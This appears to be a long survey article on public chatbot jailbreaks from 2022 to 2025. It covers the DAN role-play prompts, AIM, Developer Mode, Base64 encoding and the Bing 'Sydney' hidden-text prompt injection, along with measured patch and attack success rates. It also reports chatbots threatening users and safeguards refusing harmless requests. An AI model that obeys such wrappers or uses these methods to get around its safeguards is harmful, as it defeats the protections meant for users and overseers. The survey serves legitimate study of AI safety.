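# Patch-and-rebreak cycles of public chatbot jailbreaks, 2022–2025

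## How chatbots refuse, how jailbreaks work and what a patch is

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a chatbot to give help its maker trained it to refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Companies have blocked many published jailbreaks, but users and researchers have altered many of those to work again. How far a fix for one jailbreak protects against the next depends on how refusal works inside the model and on what the company changed.

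### Refusal as a trained tendency

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a user's question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions also appear in its training text.

The company then trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two steps used for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. This teaches it to follow instructions, so the step is commonly called "instruction tuning". In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Safety is one of those signals, along with correctness, helpfulness and whether users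 like the answer. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that a refusal is the likely continuation of prompts resembling the training examples. No one writes in a fixed rule, so a refusal becomes more or less likely depending on how closely a prompt resembles those examples. Small changes in wording can therefore change the response. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious.

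Research on models' internal workings is consistent with this. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that governs how readily it refuses. Removing the direction reduces refusals of harmful requests, and amplifying it can produce refusals of harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several such directions, each with its own style of refusal, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how readily the model refused.

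The standard explanation for why refusals fail comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is "competing objectives". A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these against each other, for instance by asking for a cheerful opening phrase after which a refusal would be an odd continuation. The second is "mismatched generalization", which means that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could both read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but their refusals often did not carry over to it. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing. The companies had already used requests like these to inform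 safety training, so the models had learned to refuse them in one form but answered them in another. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the second idea with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

OpenAI has since shifted part of the focus of its safety training from the prompt to the answer. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced the choice between complying and refusing with a reward, *r = h × s*, where *h* scores the helpfulness of the response and *s* its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is, while a safe but useless answer gets little. In a controlled comparison, this improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones, though the model's safe behavior is still a learned tendency.

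### Wrapper and request

Most jailbreaks that people share have two parts, a wrapper and a request. Suppose a bookseller trains a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks directly for the murderer's name, and the chatbot refuses. The user then writes a paragraph casting the chatbot as a retired proofreader who reads last chapters aloud, puts the same question at the end, and gets the name. The paragraph about the proofreader is the wrapper, and the question is the request. The same wrapper would work equally well for any other novel.

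Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, call the wrapper the "exploit" and the request the "payload", and treat a malicious prompt as the two joined together. A wrapper that works for many different requests is a universal jailbreak. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, which is plausible because people would have little reason to share a wrapper that worked for only one request. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks in 2023, listed wrappers with a blank for the request. Many were role-play scripts like DAN ("do anything now"), which casts ChatGPT as a character without rules.

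The split matters because a company can aim its fix at either part. If the bookseller's chatbot is trained to refuse anything about a proofreader and a cat, the user can get around the fix just by inventing a new character.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a user applies a jailbreak. For example, a model might answer 5 of 50 forbidden requests without a jailbreak, a baseline of 10%, and 35 with one, an attack success rate of 70%. If the same jailbreak gets only 8 answers after the company issues a patch, the rate has fallen to 16%, and the jailbreak's gain over the baseline has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 6.

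Chatbots can answer many forbidden questions even without a jailbreak, and this baseline is easy to forget. On GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, Shen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.685 with jailbreaks and 0.410 without. Their forbidden questions included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model mostly answered without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the success rate from 0.053 to 0.517, which is a much better indication of what they could do.

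The number of tries matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of *p* = 0.01, where 90 attempts raise the chance from 1% to about 60%. So a patch that cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 1% is a real improvement, but an attacker who makes 90 attempts will still get through more often than not. Repeated attempts can also work without any jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 plain requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes outputs very random, and counted a request as answered if any response passed. By that measure, the model answered 83%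 of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try.

A person, or more often a program, also has to decide what counts as an answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into rarely used languages as a jailbreak on three open models. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the response was. They read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A comparison of a model before and after a patch therefore needs the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge both times.

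### Kinds of patch

A patch is any change a company makes to stop a known jailbreak. Retraining the model is the slowest kind. Piet and colleagues note that it is expensive and time-consuming for a frontier model, so the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Retraining also causes false positives, in which a safeguard blocks ordinary users' harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes exaggerated refusal as a known side effect of stronger safety training, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to formulaic refusal sentences in the training examples, which make models more sensitive to superficial cues. Outsiders can see the changed behaviour but not the retraining, and they can test the change properly only if the company keeps snapshots (dated, fixed versions of the model) available.

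The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and a company can change it overnight. The best-documented case concerns flattery rather than a jailbreak. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours; training a new one would have taken far longer. A new instruction applies to every conversation, including harmless ones it was not meant for, and users normally cannot read it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its hidden prompt, and then compared that text with the one in place after the rollback.

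Filters run outside the chatbot's model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Either can be a classifier, a separate model used to block text it flags as harmful, and a company can update it without changing the chatbot's model. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for its model Fable 5 within about two and a half weeks of the US government acting on a reported jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

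In theory, an output filter can catch a harmful answer regardless of which jailbreak prompt produced it, but early filters caught little in practice. When Shen and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to GPT-3.5's responses, it lowered the average success rate of the jailbreaks they tested by only 0.091, though it lowered the rate of the most effective ones by 0.431.

The drawback for users is again false positives. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let benign uses through.

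The company chooses whether outsiders can see a filter at work. Fable 5 notifies users when its cybersecurity classifier has blocked a request, and passes the request to an older model. But it also launched with a safeguard against use in frontier AI development that reduced the model's effectiveness without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and made it visible after AI researchers objected.

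Terms of use and account bans apply to the user. The terms forbid certain uses, and a ban enforces them immediately for that account, but the wrapper still works for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. That total includes accounts banned for reasons other than jailbreaking, such as registration from an unsupported country. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The reversals are a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because not everyone appeals. Banned users know about their own bans, but the public sees only totals.

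### Five levels of change

Patch transfer is how far a patch made for one jailbreak also stops jailbreaks that differ from it. "Differ" can mean almost anything, so it helps to fix a scale. With the bookseller's chatbot, after a patch against the proofreader:

1. **The same text.** The user pastes in the original paragraph, word for word.
2. **A paraphrase.** The proofreader and the cat remain, but the user rewords the paragraph, adds typing errors or runs it through a translation program and back.
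3. **The same technique in a new wrapper.** It is still role-play, now with a lighthouse keeper who tells the plots of novels to passing ships.
4. **A different technique.** There is no role-play; the user writes the question in a code, say.
5. **Another company's model.** The user takes the original paragraph to a rival bookseller's chatbot.

A variant is a jailbreak made by rewording or reformatting an earlier one, or by combining it with another technique. Most variants fall at the second or third level. A patch directly changes only one company's system, so success at the fifth level means that a second company learned from the first or had already solved the problem.

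A variant that fails after a patch is evidence of patch transfer only if it worked before the patch. Many prompts fail on every version of a model, and including them in a test makes the patch look more effective than it is.

Attack transfer is the success of a jailbreak built for one model when a user tries it on another. Shen and colleagues tested prompts written mainly for ChatGPT on four other models, and the most effective ones succeeded at rates from 0.910 on Google's PaLM 2 to 0.973 on ChatGLM, a Chinese open model. The 0.939 rate on Dolly is weak evidence of transfer, because Dolly answered 0.857 of the questions with no jailbreak. High attack transfer shows that models share a weakness, but not what happens once somebody fixes it, since one company can patch a jailbreak thoroughly while the same text still works on other companies' models.

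### Why patches are hard to date

Companies seldom announce patches. Shen and colleagues found that most of their jailbreaks worked on the GPT-3.5 snapshot of 13 June 2023 but failed on the snapshot of 6 November. They could only infer that OpenAI had added an "undisclosed safeguard" at some point in the nearly five months between the two.

Models also change for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to it, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each often combined many smaller adjustments to training. OpenAI did not announce in advance the update that made the model sycophantic, because it expected the change to be subtle. Any such update could unintentionally break or revive a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 by collecting all their data on each model within six days.

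Chance can also make a working wrapper look patched. If a wrapper works on half of all attempts, one in eight users who try it three times will see it fail every time, and may well report that the company has fixed it.

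## DAN and other role-play prompts, December 2022 to mid-2023

The first jailbreaks to spread widely were role-play prompts. The best known, DAN, appeared on Reddit in mid-December 2022 and had reached version 9.0 by early March 2023. News reports described the successive versions as an arms race with OpenAI. Users may well have written some versions to get around patches, but they had other reasons to write new ones, and none of these reports compared how the same prompt worked before and after a known change to ChatGPT.

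### The first DAN and its successors

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced the DAN prompt to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who posted as "walkerspider". He had seen other Reddit users make ChatGPT act like a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reported that Walker spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt. He meant it to be neutral, so that the model would drop its restrictions without turning evil. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different user, Seabout, with the first set of DAN instructions, on 15 December.

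The original prompt cast ChatGPT as an AI free of the usual rules and asked for two answers to every question, one from ChatGPT and one from DAN. It also set a phrase the user could type to call the model back into character. According to Slashdot, when Walker asked for the date and time, ChatGPT answered as itself that it could not tell, then, as DAN, gave the date and the time to the minute. The double format probably helped because the model still had to answer as DAN after refusing as ChatGPT.

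Users began revising DAN almost at once. One posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December to fix problems with the original, and the user who wrote DAN 2.5 noticed that words such as "inappropriate" in the prompt tended to make ChatGPT drop the character. These revisions look more like debugging than a response to OpenAI. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023, and the language of the prompts became more controlling with each version.

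On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat. Under its rules, ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost 4 each time it refused, and would "die" when it ran out. Users could not shut ChatGPT down, but the threat did not need to be real. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained to the Post that the model only predicts a likely next word, and that in a story about a threatened character, giving in is a likely continuation.

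Two more versions, DAN 6.0 and SAM ("simple DAN"), appeared on 7 February, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* described SAM as only a few lines long, so a role-play prompt evidently did not need elaborate threats to work. Users also tried the same idea under other names, such as PACO.

By spring, other prompts had become more popular than DAN. On 13 April, Developer Mode v2 had the most votes on JailbreakChat. Users of this prompt asked ChatGPT to simulate a mode of its own software in which content policy did not apply. The prompt kept DAN's labelled second answer but replaced the rebellious character with a technical pretext. Another version added an older trick, in which ChatGPT first rants about the rules and then gives a fixed sentence that sets the rant aside. AIM, which had the second most votes,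 had ChatGPT play an immoral character, and Evil Confidant had it play a remorseless one.

The people writing these prompts had reasons other than getting around a patch. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was a fun task and a way to see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. The author of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked what he saw as ChatGPT's political bias. A higher version number therefore shows only that somebody wanted to publish a new prompt, and the old one may still have worked.

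DAN 5.0 was also unreliable from its first days. Dirks (2023), in *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT*, reported that a CNBC trial produced a violent haiku, but that the prompt apparently worked only sporadically. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, counted about two Reddit comments reporting failure for each one reporting success. He got ChatGPT to adopt the character and even to act frightened, but not to help him steal candy from a gas station. Many of the posted successes were jokes, opinions or invented facts, which are weak evidence that a prompt could extract seriously harmful help.

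### What OpenAI did and what users inferred

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that his prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had closed the loophole, changed the wording until the prompt worked again, and posted the result. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post or Vice. Its known measures from this period were all general.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it announced that it was using its Moderation API to warn about or block some unsafe content, and that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Post in December that the company was updating the model weekly, so a patch within days was at least possible.

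ChatGPT's release notes for 15 December, 9 January and 30 January, quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate*, mention factuality, mathematics and general performance but not jailbreaks. According to the December note, which appeared in the same week as Walker's prompt, ChatGPT was "now less likely to refuse to answer questions". OpenAI could have included an unannounced jailbreak fix in that update, but a reduction in refusals is hardly evidence of one. Know Your Meme dates a crackdown to around 9 January, without evidence from OpenAI.

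OpenAI's staff said more in interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that in the weeks after launch the team went through the worst examples people had found, many of them jailbreaks, and discussed how to fix each one. The company added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data, which fed into "a future model". Heaven also described adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another by writing text meant to make it produce unwanted responses. OpenAI then adds the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping the model will learn to ignore them.

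In principle, this could protect against more than the published prompts, because the attacking model can write many variations that no user has posted. The extra protection depends on how varied its attacks are, and OpenAI released no measurements. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, expected targeted adversarial training to make jailbreaking much harder, but was unsure whether the problem would go away entirely.

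OpenAI would also warn, suspend or even ban users who persistently broke its policies, though it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, a spokesperson said in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering paying people to report weaknesses.

It is well established that OpenAI trained against jailbreaks in general, but users and reporters only inferred that it blocked a particular version of DAN on a particular date. By 6 February, some Reddit users had a more specific theory, that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to stop responding to the name "DAN". Vice's test is evidence against this. On or about 7 February, when Vice thought OpenAI had added new filters, ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN. It then declined to reveal a government secret or say the worst word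 DAN knew, adding "even as DAN" to each refusal. Gorrell had much the same experience. If OpenAI did change something that week, the change seems to have affected what ChatGPT would say as DAN rather than whether it would play DAN.

### Sydney

Microsoft publicly announced its fix for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, opened in limited preview on 7 February 2023. Within days, a user named Kevin Liu got it to print its hidden instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name. In some conversations the chatbot threatened users, and in a two-hour exchange it told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him. Unlike DAN, the Sydney persona came partly from Microsoft, and it often appeared without a jailbreak.

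On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft also made Bing end the conversation when a user asked about its feelings, and changed the system prompt to forbid discussion of life, existence or sentience.

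Microsoft could apply the cap quickly, but it also cut off harmless long conversations, and many users complained that Bing had become useless. The company began loosening it within days. Tom's Hardware, in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, reported a rise to 6 turns per session and 60 per day the following Tuesday. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, a later increase came with an update that helped the model distinguish between the user's input, web results and its own output.

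A limit on conversation length does not stop a method that works in the first few turns, and people who wanted Sydney back used such a method. Cristiano Giardina built a website, Bring Sydney Back, that contained a message in an invisible font colour. Bing read the message along with the rest of the page, and the message overrode Microsoft's instructions. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, had already shown a milder form of the trick. He told Metz that he had put false details about himself on his own web page in white text, and that Bing repeated one of them a day or two later.

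The Sydney persona kept reappearing for more than a year. In February 2024 users again found prompts that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threaten people. Microsoft said the prompts were deliberate attempts to bypass its filters. On 6 August 2024 Microsoft removed the "Creative" mode, which still gave users access to the older model. Withdrawing a model is about as complete a fix as possible, but it doesn't affect other models. A few days earlier, a Twitter user had shown that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney, including a rant about Roose.

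### Old and new versions of DAN, tested together

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested the DAN family version by version. They took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, all but two of which relied on some form of pretending. They combined each prompt with 40 questions, five from each of eight categories that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They ran every combination five times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and judged the responses by hand. For each DAN version they reported one count out of 200 attempts, without stating which model it came from.

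Two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, had no restrictions. Every attempt in them succeeded, with or without a jailbreak, and they accounted for 50 of each version's 200 attempts. The last column excludes both categories.

| Version | Date given by Liu and colleagues | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 restricted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
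| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 (29%) |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 (100%) |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the older version did worse because OpenAI had gradually become aware of these patterns and started to ban them. The data fit other explanations equally well. All four versions went through the same test in the spring of 2023, so there is no February score for DAN 5.0 to compare with. Reports from February suggest that it may never have worked much better than this.

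The later prompts may simply be better written. Liu and colleagues suggest that more complex prompts that combine several techniques tend to be stronger, and users had had weeks to see which additions helped. The table also dates DAN 5.0 three weeks after it appeared on Reddit on 4 February, possibly because that is when somebody added it to JailbreakChat. If the printed dates were right, DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 would be the same age, and age could not explain why one succeeded about twice as often as the other.

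If OpenAI did patch DAN 5.0, the patch was incomplete and had almost no effect on DAN 7.0, a closely related prompt with the same character. DAN 5.0 still succeeded in 29% of restricted attempts, whereas plain questions in the same categories succeeded in only 8 of 150 attempts on GPT-4. Whether or not OpenAI patched it, there is no sign here that fixing one version of DAN protected against the next. Running DAN 5.0 on dated snapshots of the model would have been a better test, and Shen and colleagues later did this with a much larger set of jailbreaks.

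In the six restricted categories, the 78 jailbreaks succeeded in 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% on GPT-4. The rate fell most for harmful content, such as harassment and violence, from 73% to 45%. But GPT-4 was a different and more capable model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training against jailbreaks.

### Why role-play worked

In July 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, each of which gives a different reason why a patch can fall short. They had tested both on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in late April and early May, using 30 methods, including a control that left the prompt unaltered. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer or unclear.

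DAN exploits competing objectives. Its detailed instructions use the model's training to follow instructions, and the label that opens DAN's answer uses its training to continue text plausibly. To check that such details matter, Wei and colleagues compared attacks with altered versions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests when asked to begin with a cheerful, compliant phrase, but to only 6% when asked to begin with "Hello!" Rules that forbade the usual language of refusal worked on 25% of the requests, while reversed rules that invited apologies and disclaimers worked on none.

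Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. Schematically, the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, maximises *R* − *βD* − *γL*, where *R* is the reward for good responses, *D* measures how far the model has moved from the base model, *L* is its error in predicting pretraining text, and *β* and *γ* weight the two penalties. Safety enters only through *R*, so some trade-off against the other two terms is built in. A larger model trained in this way has the same trade-off. Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might require teaching human values from pretraining onwards.

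The second cause can get worse as models improve, because safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, and the full Base64 attack got harmful answers to only 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and the same attack got harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot block a harmful request written in it.

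These explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or weights of GPT-4 and Claude, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure are not well enough understood. On the second cause, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data. If that is right, a patch made by retraining should work mainly against prompts that resemble the examples used to train it.

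### A model trained against role-play

Claude v1.3 is a partial test of this, because Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that received a harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode v2 | 78% | 53% | 0% |
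| Developer Mode with rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant as system prompt | 88% | 53% | not tested |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 25% | 44% | 47% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 3% | 94% | 81% |

Role-play almost completely failed on Claude. Wei and colleagues wrote that every role-play attack had a success rate of zero, though their table lists 9%, or 3 requests, for Developer Mode with the rant. Some attacks without role-play also failed on Claude. Asking for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden topic worked on 38% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. But Base64, requests hidden among unrelated tasks and combinations of techniques were roughly as effective on Claude as on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues reported complete success on both models by a generous measure, counting a request as answered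 if any of 28 attacks worked, but the best single attack on Claude still succeeded on 84% of requests. The strongest attacks also remained effective on 317 further requests that Wei and colleagues had not seen when they designed the attacks.

Claude's protection extended beyond paraphrases to several role-play scripts with different characters, but several other techniques still got through. The evidence for the protection is weaker than the evidence for its gaps, because Wei and colleagues did not test an earlier Claude and people had written the scripts for ChatGPT. Some of the scripts might never have worked on Claude, even without special training.

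Some of the protection also blocked harmless requests. As a control, Wei and colleagues put an innocent question, whose answer was a unicorn, into each wrapper. Claude refused to answer it inside AIM and Evil Confidant, which suggests that it had learned to reject those wrappers whatever they contained. Inside both versions of Developer Mode, it named the unicorn and still refused most or all of the harmful requests, which is much closer to what a company would want. But with only one control question, it is hard to know how often Claude would have refused ordinary fiction or games.

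GPT-4's results were more uneven. It refused every request made with the Evil Confidant prompt, which had worked for two thirds of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but answered three quarters of those made with AIM, which also asked the model to play an immoral character. GPT-4's resistance to Evil Confidant depended on where the instructions appeared. When Wei and colleagues put essentially the same text in the system prompt, which software developers could write but ordinary ChatGPT users could not, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests.

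## What successive model versions show about the 2023 fixes

Nobody ran DAN 5.0 on ChatGPT before and after a known update, but researchers could later test other jailbreaks this way because OpenAI kept several dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available to software developers, who could send the same prompts to each. By November 2023, most of the widely shared wrappers had stopped working on GPT-3.5. Small changes in wording made some of them work again, and the next snapshot lost much of the protection.

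### AIM in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks ranging from prime numbers to medical exams. One test used AIM, a jailbreak that has ChatGPT play an immoral character and that by then had the most votes on JailbreakChat. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, each both plainly and inside AIM, and labelled the responses by hand. The table gives the share of questions each snapshot answered.

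| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM | 100% | 96% |

Within three months, OpenAI had cut AIM's gain over a plain question from 57 percentage points to 26 on GPT-4, but only from 98 to 88 on GPT-3.5. The March figures are close to the 75% and 97% that Wei and colleagues measured that spring with different requests, so AIM's early strength is well established. A fix to one model evidently does not protect a company's other models unless the company applies it to them too.

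Chen and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. However, the June version was also much worse at following harmless instructions. GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it usually failed by getting the capitalisation wrong. When told not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" in answering the sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

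That last result matters for jailbreaks because many wrappers contain a similar rule. Wei and colleagues had gotten harmful answers from GPT-4 to a quarter of their requests just by forbidding the usual language of refusal. A model that ignores such rules is harder to jailbreak, whether or not anyone trained it against AIM. The drop in answers to plain questions suggests that OpenAI also changed how GPT-4 handled sensitive topics. The test used only one wrapper, so it cannot separate these explanations or show whether other role-play scripts also stopped working.

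### How jailbreaks spread

Shen and colleagues tested many more wrappers. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources and used the 1,405 that users of those sources had marked as jailbreaks. To identify variants, they compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity score exceeded 0.5, and an algorithm grouped the linked prompts into 131 "communities", each roughly a wrapper and its close variants.

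About 91% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared on two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger communities averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. They include "Basic", which contains the original DAN and its close variants, and "Advanced", which contains the Developer Mode prompts. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants.

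Most of the people involved were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, and the most prolific of these refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. That user started with GPT-3.5 and quickly adapted the prompts to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. A company that read the same forums could often have a copy before most people saw it. Shen and colleagues found that some jailbreak writers tried to avoid detection by asking people not to share the prompts on public platforms. Prompts from the "Anarchy" community took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. From September 2023, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues'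 collection.

Some signs suggest that users were reacting to patches. The average length of jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. The Basic community stopped spreading after October, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching. But longer prompts may not have worked much better, since the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

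### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

For the main test, Shen and colleagues chose five wrappers from each of the 11 larger communities: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked every question in every wrapper five times, for a total of 11 × 5 × 13 × 30 × 5 = 107,250 test prompts per model. ChatGLM judged whether each response answered the question, and agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 wrappers from the smaller communities.

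They ran the test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5, with these success rates:

| Prompts | 1 March 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 6 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.416 |
| Larger communities, average | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.103 |
| Larger communities, best wrapper | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Smaller communities, average | 0.644 | 0.614 | 0.162 |
| Smaller communities, best wrapper | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

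Little changed between March and June, which agrees with the AIM result on GPT-3.5. By November, 39 of the 55 wrappers from the larger communities had success rates below 0.1. Plain requests worked as often as before, so OpenAI had not simply made the model stricter about these topics. On the November snapshot, a plain request was on average four times as likely to get an answer as a jailbreak.

Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the blocked jailbreak wrappers, and the model still refused. A safeguard that checked only the request would have let these questions through, so OpenAI's safeguard was probably reacting to the wrapper.

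OpenAI could have made this patch by putting a classifier in front of the model or by training the model to refuse when it recognised a known wrapper. The two would look much the same from the outside. Claude v1.3 had also refused a harmless question inside AIM, and in that case Wei and colleagues suspected that training was the cause.

Blocking a wrapper stops every request that users might put into it, but users can still write a new wrapper. The company could broaden the safeguard, but Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A safeguard broad enough to catch new role-play jailbreaks would probably also block some of those ordinary prompts.

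The November safeguard also worked against lesser-known wrappers. Average success in the smaller communities fell from 0.614 to 0.162, almost as far as in the larger ones. This could be patch transfer, but OpenAI may also have had copies of these prompts. Many were on public websites, and anyone who tried one on ChatGPT sent it to OpenAI.

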